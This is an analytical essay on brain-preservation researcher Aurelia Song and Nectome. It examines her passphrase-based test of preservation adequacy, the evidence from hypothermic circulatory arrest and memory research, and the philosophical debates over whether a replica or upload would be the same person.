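# Aurelia Song (formerly Robert McIntyre) on personal identity and survival through brain preservation

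## What Song says must be preserved: the passphrase test

Aurelia Song is a brain-preservation researcher and the founder of Nectome, an Oregon company that plans to preserve terminally ill people immediately after legal death so that others might one day revive them. She published her earlier work as Robert McIntyre. Song holds that a person's lasting memories and character lie in the brain's physical structure. If that structure survives, she argues, a later technology could in principle restore the person, although no one can do so today. Her work grew out of cryonics, the practice of freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them, which Song and Dever date to the 1960s in *Brain Freeze*.

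As a master's student at MIT, Song volunteered for the Brain Preservation Foundation, which the neuroscientist Ken Hayworth co-founded because he doubted that cryonics companies were preserving the brain's fine structure. That structure includes synapses, the junctions through which one nerve cell influences another, and their strength changes with learning. A connectome is the complete map of a brain's nerve cells and the synapses between them. In 2010, according to its paper *Setting standards for brain preservation quality*, the foundation established a prize for a technique that could store an entire brain for the long term without losing this detail.

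Song won the prize with aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation, a method she developed with the cryobiologist Greg Fahy. The operator first pumps a fixative through the blood vessels. The fixative is glutaraldehyde, a chemical relative of formaldehyde, which links proteins together and locks the tissue in place. The operator then slowly adds antifreeze compounds and puts the brain in cold storage. Cryonics companies had used the antifreeze without the fixative, and it dehydrated and crushed the brain. *Nectome* (2026), Max Harms's account of visiting the company as a customer, dates the prize for a rabbit brain to 2016 and the prize for a pig brain to 2018. Song is now Nectome's chief technology officer and president of its board, and Jessica Radley is its chief executive.

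Song's *Less Dead* (March 2026) opened advance sales to the public. In the discussion beneath it, the company estimated a 75 percent chance that it could serve clients by July 2026 and a 90 percent chance by December. By May it had said there that it had not preserved anyone yet, and it later said it expected the Foundation to certify it for human preservation "within the year". It is unclear whether it has preserved anyone since.

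### From backing up minds to preserving people

Nectome went public in March 2018 with an offer to "back up your mind", and the press focused on the fact that the process would kill the customer. Donnelly (2018) said so in the headline of *Nectome Wants to Preserve Your Brain for Decades*. Weeks later the MIT Media Lab ended its subcontract with the company. Fortune's *MIT Ends Contract With Nectome* (2018) reported two scientific doubts from MIT. Neuroscientists did not know whether any method could preserve all the kinds of biomolecules involved in memory and the mind, and nobody knew whether a person's consciousness could be recreated.

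The pitch matched what Song was then telling technical audiences. In *Nectome and aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation*, a talk she gave shortly before the pig-brain prize, she modeled her plan on a hobby project involving the 6502, an early computer chip. The hobbyists photographed a dead chip under a microscope, mapped its transistors and connections, and built a simulation of the circuit that could run the chip's old software. Song wanted to do the same for a human brain. The plan required destructive scanning, which destroys the brain while reading out its structure, and then an emulation, a computer simulation of a particular brain detailed enough to reproduce that person's thought and behavior. She told the audience that she was not bringing the brain back to life. She compared a fixed brain to a precious book set in clear epoxy, which nobody would open again without extreme measures,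 though a determined reader could slice or X-ray the block and recover the story.

By 2026 she had stopped committing the company to that route. In *Less Dead* she describes Nectome as agnostic between uploading, biological revival and any other method, and invites clients to say which they would accept. In a second essay that year, Song defends preserving people before anyone can revive them. She sets aside the metaphysical continuity of the self because she sees it as a question about revival, not preservation.

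It is harder to tell how far her private opinion moved. Harms thinks the company marketed itself badly in 2018 and should have been neutral about revival from the start, and he reports that uploading remains the obvious use for people like Song. Her standard for preservation is older than the company's neutrality about revival. In *Notes on Robert McIntyre's brain preservation talk*, a listener records her telling the Long Now Foundation, around 2021, that preserving things means keeping different things different, which is separate from understanding them. She said she could preserve Chinese books without being able to read Chinese.

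### Three claims that need separate evidence

Someone who says that preservation works may mean that fixation keeps the information that makes up a person's memories and character. They may be making the stronger claim that this information is enough to rebuild someone with those memories and that character. Or they may mean that the rebuilt person would be the same person who died.

In 2018, Song acknowledged a practical gap between preserving information and being able to rebuild from it. Researchers had mapped the connectome of *C. elegans*, a tiny worm, but could not simulate the animal because they did not know whether most of its synapses excite or inhibit the next cell. She compared the problem to a circuit diagram with the resistors and capacitors unmarked. A map of the wiring alone would leave out this information, but preserved tissue may well contain it, as molecules that a suitable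 stain would reveal.

Staining brain tissue will not settle whether the rebuilt person is the one who died. If engineers built a replica from information about a person, and it matched that person in memory and character, the match would show that the two are exactly alike. It would not show that they are numerically identical, meaning one and the same thing. On the psychological account, a person survives through continuity of memory, character and other mental features, so a good enough match may be all that survival requires. On the biological account, a person is a living organism and survives only if that organism does.

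### How the test works

Song built her 2026 test to answer what she calls the immediate revival objection, which holds that nobody can show preservation works because nobody can revive a preserved person. She replies that an archivist can judge an archive before anyone can use it. The San Diego Frozen Zoo began storing cells from endangered animals in 1975, before anyone had cloned a mammal or invented the standard method for copying DNA. Its founder knew that the cells contained DNA and that cold would preserve it, which Song considers enough to judge the archive.

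Her test uses the mathematical idea of an injective function, which never gives the same output for two different inputs. Here the function is the preservation method, the input is a living person, and the output is the preserved remains. The method is adequate if any two people who differ in a meaningful way would always leave physically different remains. The remains would then determine who the person was in every meaningful respect, even if nobody yet knows how to work that out from them.

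In the 2018 talk she had described a laboratory version of the test. Researchers would train five mice to fear something, leave five untrained, preserve all ten brains, and ask someone to sort them into the two groups. Ten mice can be divided into two groups of five in 126 ways, so a perfect sort would be unlikely by chance. Success would show that the method had preserved a trace of the fear memory, and the sorter would not need to know what any mouse remembered. Song thought researchers could rank preservation methods by how accurately the brains were sorted.

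Physical difference alone is too easy a standard. Song notes that, according to physics, no process ever destroys information, so even cremation would pass. The heat and light from two different bodies differ in ways that in principle encode everything about each. But that radiation leaves in all directions at the speed of light, and no one will ever collect it. She therefore adds a second condition, that the information must stay within a reasonably accessible boundary around the person.

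Even so, a method could scramble a brain beyond any hope of reading and still pass the test, as long as different brains came out scrambled differently and stayed in one place. The listener at the Long Now talk objected that information nobody can ever read has not survived in any useful sense. Song accepts that her definition allows this kind of encryption, but she denies that fixation is an example, because the chemical reaction is local and predictable and contains nothing like a secret key that varies from person to person. That is a good answer about glutaraldehyde. The test is still somewhat loose as a general standard, because "reasonably accessible" depends on what future readers can do, and Song had wanted to judge preservation without having to know that.

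### The passphrase, the coffee and the breakfast

Song uses behavioral distinctness to judge which differences between people are meaningful. Two people are behaviorally distinct if an observer can tell them apart fairly reliably, through questions or other observations of behavior, and the difference is stable, repeatable and lasts longer than 24 hours. She calls the absence of such a difference behavioral continuity.

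Song has memorized a 26-character passphrase that unlocks her password manager. Suppose a copy of her were identical except that she remembered one letter differently. The two would share a childhood, a sense of humor and a career, and their friends might never notice a difference. But only Song could unlock the password manager, whenever they tried. The two are therefore behaviorally distinct, and a preservation method is inadequate if it would leave identical remains whichever of them it preserved. Song adds that if a pill or an operation left her unable to open the password manager, it would be fair to say it had damaged her.

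Song's other examples show what a preservation method may lose. She considers a version of herself who has just drunk coffee continuous with one who has not, because caffeine wears off within the day. The same applies to a version who ate a different breakfast a few days ago, since neither version remembers the meal. The effects of anesthesia also wear off. Song asks the reader to devise a test that could detect whether someone was anesthetized while asleep, based on their behavior a few days later, and expects the reader to fail. She also counts herself continuous with a copy from a *Star Trek* transporter, the fictional machine that takes travelers apart and reassembles them elsewhere, as long as it copies competently.

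Song says the 24-hour threshold rules out many short-lived biological processes that might otherwise cause trouble for fixation. She defends it by arguing that most people would accept losing a day of memories to a medical procedure. This defense does not quite fit her definition, which concerns how long a difference would last rather than how recent a memory is. If she changed her passphrase in the morning and underwent preservation that afternoon, losing the new phrase would make her a distinct person under the definition, because she would otherwise have remembered it for years. Under the defense, the same loss would be acceptable. The damage would probably be small, since in the Long Now talk she said that lasting structural change begins about two hours after learning.

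To pass the one-letter test, fixation has to keep whatever physical difference the letter makes. Song, who locates lasting memory in the synapses, argues that this difference is large by molecular standards. Learning often doubles or halves the size of a synapse, a change involving hundreds of thousands of proteins. Glutaraldehyde turns the inside of a cell into a gel in about a minute. In a 2014 study she cites, Wilhelm and colleagues found all 62 kinds of synaptic protein they looked for in fixed tissue. Other researchers photographed a stretch of nerve cell in a living mouse, fixed the brain, found the same cell under an electron microscope and saw the same synapses. Not every molecule has to survive. The number of receptors at a synapse helps set its strength, but an observer can estimate that number from a neighboring protein or from the size of the synapse, so the difference would persist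 even if fixation removed the receptors.

This is solid evidence that fixation keeps synapses in place, but less direct evidence that it keeps a passphrase. Song says the evidence would fail if fixation were found to rearrange connections while leaving tissue that looked normal. The method also has to work reliably outside the laboratory, on each client. One commenter under *Less Dead* pointed out that Nectome's 2026 trial under realistic conditions used five pigs, and that the first two attempts failed because of a misplaced tube.

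### Why the measure is not a test of identity

Song does not use behavioral distinctness to decide whether two versions are the same person. A reader might use it that way because her examples are all about versions of herself, but it would work badly for that purpose.

As a test of personal identity, Song's measure of behavioral distinctness would divide a single life into many people. Anyone learns and forgets enough in a month for a patient questioner to notice, so you are behaviorally distinct from yourself a month ago. Song says this herself, and notes that her measure is much stricter than the ordinary notion of a continuing self. The test would also count two perfect replicas in adjoining rooms as one person because no question could tell them apart, but they are plainly two people, since one can eat while the other goes hungry.

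There is also a logical obstacle to treating continuity as numerical identity, which is transitive: if A is B, and B is C, then A is C. In a row of 101 hypothetical versions of Song, the first types the last letter of the passphrase correctly every time, the second 99 times in a hundred, the third 98, and so on down to a version who never gets it right. An examiner who allows each version ten tries cannot reliably tell neighbors apart, but can immediately tell the first from the last. By this standard, each version is continuous with her neighbors, but the first and last are distinct. The preservation test avoids this problem because it compares only two people at a time and never has to sort them into groups.

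Song replies that her measure is strictly functional, not metaphysical. In a footnote, she compares it to the standard people already apply when they ask whether a patient has come through anesthesia unharmed, and she leaves the continuity of the self and the problem of consciousness to whoever attempts revival. This succeeds as a defense of the measure, but it limits what she can conclude. She ends the essay by judging her method adequate to "transfer someone to the future", but a functional test supports only the narrower claim that whoever wakes could behave just as the person who died would have. Calling that a transfer assumes that the two are one person, and a buyer who wants to live again relies on the same assumption.

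### Memories that need someone else

A long reply in the discussion under *Less Dead* is almost certainly by Song, since the writer speaks of "my chemicals" and of a process she has made. She tells of a weed killer whose makers counted any plant it killed as a weed, including pretty white flowers. She warns that a preservationist can make the same mistake by deciding that a person consists of whatever the fixative captures. She gives a qualified yes to the question of whether preserving all the synapses preserves all the memories, saying that it does in many important senses.

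Her exception is a couple married for fifty years. One of them tells a story about a small cabin, forgets a man's name and turns to the other, who supplies it, as has happened for the last twenty years. She asks which brain holds the complete memory. She also mentions a friend's account that the Romans used their houses to remember important things, and a glue from her childhood whose smell would surely bring something back if anyone still made it. She writes that if a person were cut off from family and surroundings, some of their memories would be like an encrypted drive whose key someone has thrown away.

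That comparison fits poorly with her formal test, under which encrypted information still counts as preserved. If the husband's synapses were preserved perfectly, nothing would count as lost under the test, yet if he were revived alone he would never finish the story. His behavior depends on who is with him, and the definition of behavioral distinctness does not specify who should be present during questioning. Song's remedy is to preserve so many people that nobody is revived alone. That would help the couple if they both signed up, but it would not bring back the glue.

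## The patient whose brain activity stops: is structure enough?

In 2009 Song was taking an introductory neuroscience class at MIT when a teaching assistant mentioned deep hypothermic circulatory arrest. Surgeons use it when they need to work on the heart or the great vessels with no blood flowing. They cool the patient to about 20 °C or below, stop the circulation for up to an hour, then restore it and warm the patient. Heartbeat and breathing stop, and an electroencephalogram (EEG), recorded through the scalp, usually shows no electrical activity in the brain. Song says this got her interested in preservation. Fixation holds a brain's structure in place but ends all its activity, so her project depends on a person being able to lose brain activity and get it back.

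She explains the alternative with Ted Chiang's short story "Exhalation", whose characters have brains driven by compressed air. A constant stream of air holds tiny gold leaves in position, and the pattern of leaves is the character's memory. If the air stops, the leaves fall limp, and restoring the pressure brings back a blank mind. Song writes that if human brains worked this way, she would be working on something else, such as longevity. She argues that they don't, because cooling can stop a brain's activity and people still recover with their memories and character, so survival cannot require continuous brain activity. Anyone who thinks it does must conclude that these patients die in surgery and that different people wake up.

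### How silent the brain is, and how well it recovers

Song's most vivid example is Anna Bågenholm, a Swedish doctor who fell headfirst through the ice on a stream while skiing in Norway in May 1999 and was stuck there for 80 minutes. She breathed from an air pocket for about half that time before her heart stopped, and her temperature fell to 13.7 °C. *Resuscitation from accidental hypothermia of 13.7 degrees C with circulatory arrest*, the case report in the *Lancet* (2000), describes "good physical and mental recovery" after nine hours of resuscitation. She woke ten days later paralyzed from the neck down, but she was back at work that October. Song describes her brain as having been completely silent. That is a reasonable guess from her temperature, but accounts of the rescue mention a flat heart trace rather than a brain recording. *Ice Water Drowning Survival After 147-Minute Submersion*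 (Bartoli, Wong and colleagues, 2025) describes a more extreme case, in which an eight-year-old boy recovered after at least 147 minutes under pond ice.

Most people who get that cold by accident die, and surgical patients are better evidence because they are monitored. Stecker, Cheung and colleagues (2001), in *Deep hypothermic circulatory arrest*, recorded the EEGs of 109 patients during cooling. The EEG went silent at 17.8 °C on average, but patients varied widely. Only 60 percent had a silent EEG by 18 °C or after 30 minutes of cooling. The only sure predictors of silence were a temperature below 12.5 °C and more than 50 minutes of cooling. Song's statement that brain activity stops completely at around 16 °C is therefore too strong for some patients.

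She concedes that single cells may still fire occasionally when the EEG is flat, but argues that they can no longer work together. When researchers shocked a chilled patient's wrist with ten to fifty times the current of a normal nerve signal, the pulse died out before it reached the cortex. Individual neurons lose the ability to fire at about 12 °C on average, and the most cold-resistant at about 4 °C. In a 1961 series of 50 surgical patients, five whose core temperature fell below 11.8 °C survived neurologically intact, the coldest of whom reached 4.2 °C.

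A recent study found brain activity in some warmer patients during circulatory arrest. In *Consciousness in deep hypothermic circulatory arrest*, Ross, Jan and colleagues (2025) tested whether awareness could be studied during the procedure. They describe a study across ten hospitals, though all 36 patients came from six of them. While the patients' circulation was stopped, a tablet played the words "apple, pear, banana" through headphones. Nobody remembered hearing them. When asked for the first three fruits that came to mind, three of 35 patients gave those three, but Ross and colleagues acknowledge that this may be luck because the fruits are so common. Only nine patients had usable EEG recordings. During the arrest, six of these were flat and three showed delta waves, the slow waves typical of deep sleep. The patients' lowest temperatures averaged 19.7 °C, so some leftover activity is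 not very surprising, although all three traces had been flat just before the circulation stopped. This is a good reason not to assume that brain activity stops in every patient, but Song's argument requires only that it stops in some patients who then recover.

Whether they recover undamaged is less clear than she suggests. *Deep Hypothermic Circulatory Arrest in Patients With High Cognitive Needs*, a 2009 paper by Percy, Widman and colleagues, reports what she calls her favorite null result in science. It studied people in demanding jobs, who would presumably notice a cognitive loss. Of 45 former patients who were mailed questionnaires, 29 replied. Their arrests had lasted 27 minutes on average. On a scale where 3 meant "not much change", patients rated themselves 3.01 and their relatives, usually a spouse, rated them 3.00. The scores of 21 people who had aortic surgery without circulatory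 arrest were almost identical. But the 16 who did not reply may have included those who did worst, and a questionnaire cannot detect a loss that neither the patient nor the relative has noticed.

Formal testing finds more damage. Hughes, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Neurocognitive Dysfunction After Short (<20 Minutes) Duration Hypothermic Circulatory Arrest*, tested 170 patients before surgery and four weeks after it. About 40 percent had declined by at least one standard deviation in at least one of five areas of thinking. The study had no comparison group whose circulation kept running. Chau, Friedman and colleagues included one in *Deep Hypothermic Circulatory Arrest Effectively Preserves Neurocognitive Function*, and found deficits in 11 of 29 patients with arrest and 13 of 33 without it. Most of the harm therefore seems to come from having heart surgery. The arrest may add some, since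 Hughes and colleagues found that longer arrests were associated with greater loss of connectivity in the right frontal lobe. Still, a lower score on a memory test a month after a major operation is far from the total loss of memory that Chiang's characters would have woken with.

### The chilled brain restarts itself

The surgical evidence supports less than Song needs. A patient cooled to 16 °C still has a living brain, with intact membranes and cells that are burning fuel very slowly. When warm blood returns, those cells resume firing on their own. In a companion paper, Stecker and colleagues followed the same 109 patients through rewarming and found that responses to nerve stimulation returned first, then bursts of activity separated by silence, then continuous activity. Warming a fixed brain cannot restart its activity, because glutaraldehyde has locked its proteins together and the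 electrical charge across its membranes has drained away.

Circulatory arrest shows that a person can survive a pause in neural firing, but not that a person can survive the loss of everything fixation destroys, because the chilled brain kept most of it. That difference may be decisive for someone who holds the biological account. Even someone who cares only about memory has reason to worry, since the chilled brain may retain something that it needs to recover and that fixation would remove. Song raises a version of this worry herself, admitting that she cannot rule out a rare protein that is essential to memory and survives cooling but not fixation.

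Song argues that cells store the same information several times over. Her example is the receptors that help set a synapse's strength. Half of them wear out within 30 hours, yet a synapse can stay stable for years. The cell must therefore keep some record of how many receptors to install. It uses hundreds of different proteins for this, so losing any one of them need not erase the record. Each memory is also spread over many synapses. A single synapse fails to transmit more than half the time, so neurons tend to connect to each other at several points.

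A finding about cooled neurons gives her some support. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, cite work on dendritic spines, the small bumps on a nerve cell that receive many of its synapses. Spines on mature neurons from the hippocampus, a region important for memory, disappeared when the neurons were cooled and came back in the same places on rewarming. That counts against the idea that the spines alone hold memories, but it also means the cell had a second record of where they belonged.

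Song's redundancy argument is persuasive for synaptic strength, the case she works through. For everything else, it is a general expectation about biology. Her chemical evidence does not settle those other cases either. She cites a 2010 study in which fixed rat brain yielded as much protein as freshly frozen rat brain, but a bulk measurement would miss the loss of a rare protein.

### Erasing a memory by shrinking its synapses

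The best evidence that memory lies in structure comes from experiments in which altering particular synapses removes a particular memory. In one that Song cites, from 2015, Akiko Hayashi-Takagi and colleagues gave mice an engineered protein that gathers in recently strengthened spines and makes them shrink under blue light. The mice learned to stay on a rotating rod, which strengthened a set of spines in the motor cortex. When the researchers turned on the light, those spines shrank and the mice lost much of what they had learned. The same light left the rod skill intact when the labeled spines had been strengthened by learning a different motor task. This rules out the light itself, or general injury to the area, as the cause.

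Goto and colleagues (2021), whom Song also cites, used light to cancel the strengthening of synapses in mice during chosen periods. They found that a new memory depended on synapses strengthening in the hippocampus soon after learning, again in the hippocampus during sleep the same day, and in the cortex during sleep on the second day. A new memory evidently takes more than a day to settle, so preservation would interrupt this process for a client's most recent memories. Song is willing to lose a day of memories, which covers most of that loss but perhaps not all.

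Both experiments show that a memory depends on certain synapses, but not that those synapses contain all of it. Similarly, cutting a wire can silence a radio even though the wire does not contain the music. Song quotes twenty papers and textbooks to show that her field agrees that synapses are the basis of memory. However, *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?* (Abraham, Jones and Glanzman, 2019) found that the vast majority of studies support a role for synapses in storage, but that conclusive evidence was still missing.

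### What 312 neuroscientists think

In late 2024, Zeleznikow-Johnston and two colleagues tested the supposed consensus by surveying 33 specialists in the physical basis of memory and 279 neuroscientists drawn from the abstract books of a computational neuroscience conference. The response rate was only 12 percent among the specialists they reached and 7 percent among the others. One of the three researchers works for the European Biostasis Foundation, a human preservation organization, though the invitation described the survey only as one about memory.

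About 70 percent of respondents agreed with Song that long-term memories lie mainly in the connections between neurons and the strengths of synapses, rather than in molecular details. They were less sure that those memories could be read. When asked whether anyone could in theory recover even one non-trivial memory, such as a password, from a static snapshot of a whole brain that included its molecules, about 46 percent thought so and 32 percent did not. When asked what else might be needed, respondents most often chose a recording of the brain's changing activity.

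The survey then asked about aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation by name and told respondents to assume that it had gone perfectly.

| Question about a perfectly preserved animal brain | Median estimate |
|---|---|
| Does it retain enough to decode at least some long-term memories? | 41% |
| Could it yield an emulation that reproduces the animal's long-term memory behavior? | 40% |
| Could it do so if researchers had also recorded that animal's brain cells in life? | 62% |

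The field is split on the first question. Answers clustered around 75 percent and around 10 percent, so few people held the median view. Memory specialists gave lower estimates, with a median of 30 percent compared with 50 percent for the rest, but their group was so small that the difference could be due to chance.

The last row is the most awkward for Song. It suggests that respondents expect a recording made during life to supply something the structure lacks, and a client whose brain has already been fixed can no longer provide one. A 40 percent chance may be well worth taking for someone who is dying anyway, but it is much lower than the confidence Song expresses in claiming that neuroscience today has "more than sufficient knowledge to confidently preserve".

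### Preserving a brain after death

Real preservations will not be perfect. Song won the prizes for work on anesthetized animals whose hearts were still beating when the operation began. The law does not allow that for people. A Nectome client has to take lethal medication under an aid-in-dying law, and the surgery can start only after a declaration of death, by which time the brain is running out of oxygen. Song once thought she would have about two hours, but her later experiments on rats put the limit at about twelve minutes. She reached one donated human body 90 minutes after death, and its brain is the best-preserved whole human brain she has ever seen. But Hayworth did not think its connections were traceable, which would mean that an observer could follow each synapse back to the neurons it joins.

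Nectome's 2026 preprint describes pigs that the company preserved after death. Surgery on one pig took four and a half minutes, and Song reports that its brain appears traceable in 3D electron microscope images. For an outside review, she invited Andrew Critch, cofounder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, to watch her preserve a rat after a five-minute wait. He picked eight brain slices with a random number generator and took them to a microscopy lab at Berkeley. Half came from a hemisphere that Song had left in an oven at 60 °C overnight to show how stable the tissue was. After consulting several neuroscientists, Critch judged both sets traceable and recommended a $550,000 investment in Nectome.

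Choosing slices at random was a sensible precaution, since a company could otherwise show only its best ones. But one rat and five pigs, with two failures, are too few to show how often the method would work on clients. Traceability is also a standard for wiring, so a brain could meet it and still have lost some of the molecules that set each connection's strength.

### From a map to a working mind

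Song says a neuroscientist who doubts uploading is likely to bring up *C. elegans*. Researchers published their map of the worm's 302 neurons in 1986. The skeptic's argument is that if forty years have not been enough to simulate those neurons, the prospects for simulating a human brain, which has tens of billions, look poor.

The objection is stronger against maps than against preserved tissue, because later researchers could go back to the tissue for whatever a map left out. The worm does show that nobody yet knows which measurements would be enough. The median respondent to a survey by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues gave even odds that a worm would be emulated by about 2045, a mouse by 2065 and a human by 2125. On that timeline, a client would need to stay in storage for about a century.

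Researchers have had more success with the fruit fly. They built a model of its whole brain from electron microscope images of preserved slices, and the model partly reproduced how a fly feeds. This is some evidence that a fixed brain retains enough to recover what the living one did. But feeding is an instinct, as Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues point out, and a model could reproduce it without containing anything a particular fly had learned. A better test for Song would be to train two flies differently, fix their brains, and see whether models built from them behaved differently. That would still leave open whether a working emulation of a person would be that person.

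### The demand for a revival first

Some people will believe in preservation only when they see a preserved person revived. Song respects this standard because it requires no theory of how the brain works. In a footnote addressed to AI readers, she says that preserving an AI already meets it, since anyone can restore the system and check.

For people, she answers with the example of the San Diego Frozen Zoo. She estimates that when it opened in 1975, the disk space to store one scanned genome would have cost about $200 million. She also likes the example of the monks who tried to unroll the carbonized Herculaneum scrolls, failed, and kept them anyway. Computers and CT scanning later made it possible to read them.

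The zoo's founder had two advantages that Song lacks. Biologists had shown in 1949 that sperm cells could survive freezing and thawing. By 1966 they had worked out the genetic code, in which each group of three DNA letters, called a codon, specifies one building block of a protein. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues write that memory researchers agree that synapses are crucial but have not agreed on which of their features, if any, corresponds to a codon.

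Song has a partial reply to the second point. She says she would have advised the zoo to start in the early 1960s, when the genetic code was still largely unknown, and to freeze whole animals in case certain cells turned out to hold something special. This is a good argument for preserving people now, since most who wait to see a revival will be buried or cremated before one happens, but it gives much less reason to be confident that the preservation will work.

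## The destroyed original: would a replica be the same person?

John Greer, the blogger who took notes on Song's Long Now talk, interviewed her for more than three hours about a year later. By his account, they agreed about most things but disagreed about a thought experiment involving a trip to Mars. A machine on Earth records a traveler's body and brain in full detail, destroying them in the process. A second machine on Mars uses the record to build a replica, who remembers stepping into the first machine. Song would make the trip, but Greer would not.

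Greer imagines someone pricking the hand of his perfect replica. The replica would feel it but Greer wouldn't, just as he wouldn't taste a hamburger the replica ate. He would rather his replica felt pleasure than pain, but he would prefer to eat the hamburger himself. If the machine destroyed him, he would experience nothing more, however much the replica enjoyed Mars.

Greer reports that Song values her memories surviving and the algorithm of her consciousness running somewhere, so she accepts being destroyed as long as copies with her memories exist. His written summary covers her side of the argument in that one sentence. His list of topics includes further questions, such as whether she would care equally about her own torture and a copy's, but not her answers.

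In Digital Trends' *Meet the man on a controversial mission to preserve and digitize your brain*, Song concedes that a copy did not live through the person's life, since it has only just been assembled. She also calls the copy "absolutely continuous with the person", because its brain would be different if the person had had different experiences. That is true, but it doesn't show that the copy is the same person, since a footprint depends on a foot in the same way without being the foot.

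Because people interested in preservation often disagree about this, the Brain Preservation Foundation's *The Transporter Test and the Three Camps of Brain Preservation* offers a test that sorts readers into Reanimators, Uploaders and Uncertains by their view of the "copy problem".

### Why one person cannot be two

The trip to Mars leaves one replica and no original. Suppose instead that the machine on Earth fails to destroy Greer, and he walks out of it while his replica walks out on Mars. Or suppose it does destroy him, but the machine on Mars builds two replicas from the same record, and one gets a hamburger while the other gets his hand pricked.

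Greer cannot be both replicas. If he were numerically identical to the one with the hamburger and to the one with the sore hand, they would be identical to each other, but one is in pain and the other isn't, so they are two people. The same machine built both from the same record, so there is no reason to pick one over the other, and it seems that he is neither.

Suppose that Mars builds only the replica with the hamburger. He and everything that connects him to Greer are exactly as they were when there were two replicas. If he was not Greer then, it is hard to see how the absence of the second replica could make him Greer.

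The same reasoning applies when the original survives. Almost everyone would say that the man who walks out of the machine on Earth is Greer and the man on Mars is not. If an attendant then shot the man on Earth, nothing about the man on Mars would change. *Uploads, Faxes, and You* (Goldwater 2021) recounts David Chalmers's version of this argument, about a man called Dave. If an upload isn't Dave while Dave is alive, killing Dave cannot turn the upload into him. Otherwise identity would be "unacceptably extrinsic", meaning who you are would depend on what happened to somebody else.

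This argument may prove too much. Surgeons sometimes remove half of a patient's brain to treat epilepsy, and families and doctors say that the patient has survived. Wiley and Koene (2016), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, draw on a thought experiment in which each half of one brain goes on living in a new body. By the reasoning above, neither new person is the patient, so the patient would not survive even if surgeons transplanted one half and threw the other away. Anyone who thinks a person could survive on half a brain, in whichever body, must therefore reject a step in the argument, whatever they believe about replicas. Wiley and Koene conclude that the possibility of a duplicate does not settle what happens when there isn't one.

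### Nozick, Parfit and Wiley

Robert Nozick argues in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981) that a later person is you if they continue you closely enough and nobody else continues you as closely. Whether someone is you can therefore depend on who else exists. On this view, a single replica on Mars would be Greer. If Greer walked out of the machine on Earth, he would be the closer continuer, because he would have the old body as well as the memories. If there were two equally close replicas, neither would be Greer, and he would be dead.

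These verdicts match most people's first reactions, but they make Greer's survival depend on whether a technician in another building presses a button to make a second replica. A tie-breaking rule would not help much. Bauer (2025), in *The Problem of Smith*, imagines several uploads of one man, rejects tie-breakers such as which of them wakes first, and argues for a soul. A soul could determine which upload was Smith, but nobody else would know which upload had it.

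In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit argues that what matters in survival is psychological continuity and connectedness, whatever the cause, rather than identity. He calls this Relation R. Greer would have this relation to each of two replicas, just as he would to one. Neither would be Greer, but it would be strange to call the result as bad as death when either replica alone would have been a success.

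Parfit also considers a traveler who survives the scan but learns that it has damaged his heart and that he will die within days. He talks to his replica on Mars, who loves the traveler's wife and will finish the traveler's book. Parfit thinks that dying while the replica lives on is about as good as ordinary survival. Most people in the traveler's position would still be terrified. Parfit's own arguments convinced him, but he expected always to have doubts at some level.

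Wiley (2023), in *Nondestructive Mind Uploading and the Stream of Consciousness*, keeps the word "identity" but applies it in only one direction, from a later person back to an earlier one whose life they remember. Two people can then both have been Greer without being each other. Wiley compares a person to Beethoven's Fifth, which remains one symphony however many recordings exist. The comparison adds little to Wiley's account, in which memory connects a person to their past, and it is limited because a symphony stays the same while a person forms new memories every day.

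| | One replica, original destroyed | One replica, original survives | Two replicas, original destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nozick | The replica is you | Only the original is you | You are dead |
| Parfit | You have what matters in survival | Both people have what matters | Neither is you, but both have what matters |
| Wiley | The replica was you | Both people were you | Both replicas were you |

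Parfit and Wiley disagree less than they appear to in the table. Wiley says Parfit solved the problem by treating strict identity as unimportant, while Wiley himself prefers to keep the word "identity" in a looser sense. Wiley's version has the advantage of giving the same answer in all three cases, but only because "identity" no longer means being one and the same thing.

Song's reported remarks fit Parfit best, though this is an interpretation that Greer does not make. She seems not to mind how many copies there are, whereas on Nozick's view a second replica would kill her. She also told Digital Trends that a copy did not live the original's life. Wiley disagrees. He holds that if a person saw the Grand Canyon before the scan, the upload's memory of seeing it is true. In 2026 Song doubted whether questions about the continuity of the self could be "operationalized at all". This is close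 to Parfit's view that some questions about identity are empty, meaning that nothing is left to find out once we know all the facts.

Her position is hardest to accept when the original survives the copying. If he spent ten minutes in a waiting room before an attendant killed him, his death would erase ten minutes of memories, far less than the day Song is willing to lose. It would therefore destroy almost nothing that, in Greer's account, she values. She could object that the man doesn't want to die, but that would mean something matters besides memories and an algorithm.

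### The fax machine

As a child, Goldwater could not understand how his father's fax machine sent a sheet of paper down a telephone line, or why the paper was still there afterward. He later realized that the machine sends instructions, which a machine at the other end uses to print a second sheet. By the same reasoning, he argues, a scanner could send a person only if the person were the information and not the brain that stores it.

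A brain transplant and an upload would both put old memories in a new body, but only the transplant keeps the original brain. In Goldwater's terms, the transplant is like mailing a letter and the upload is like faxing it. *From Carbon to Silicon*, a student thesis from Caltech, describes a dying crash victim who must choose between the two, and recommends the upload because it preserves functional and psychological continuity.

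Goldwater does not conclude that uploading is impossible. A novel survives the burning of its manuscript if copies remain, but a painting is lost when its canvas burns. If people are like novels, any number of replicas could be the same person, just as any number of printed copies contain the same book, and the two replicas on Mars would no longer be a logical problem. If people are like paintings, a replica is at best a perfect forgery. Goldwater argues that the leading theories of personal identity, including those based on memory, all treat people like paintings.

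Song asked Digital Trends why a perfect copy of a painting should be less valuable than a famous original, and called authenticity a "collective fiction". If a robot repeated a painter's exact brush strokes, she said, it would be as though the painter were controlling it from beyond the grave. She may be right about what paintings are worth, but two equally valuable paintings are still separate objects, and burning one destroys it even if the other survives. The comparison with novels has a different problem, which is that a novel cannot feel anything. If someone pricks a replica's hand, the pain is felt by that particular replica rather than by the text that all the replicas share.

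Chalmers argues from gradual replacement that a person could survive as a replica. He imagines surgeons replacing one percent of Dave's brain with equivalent silicon circuits every month. Dave survives each replacement, and after a hundred months his brain is entirely silicon. If the process took hours instead of months, and then only an instant, it seems that Dave should still survive, even though his whole brain is replaced at once. Goldwater replies that replacing a thing's parts does not send it anywhere. Replacing a sheet of paper bit by bit, for example, does not fax it.

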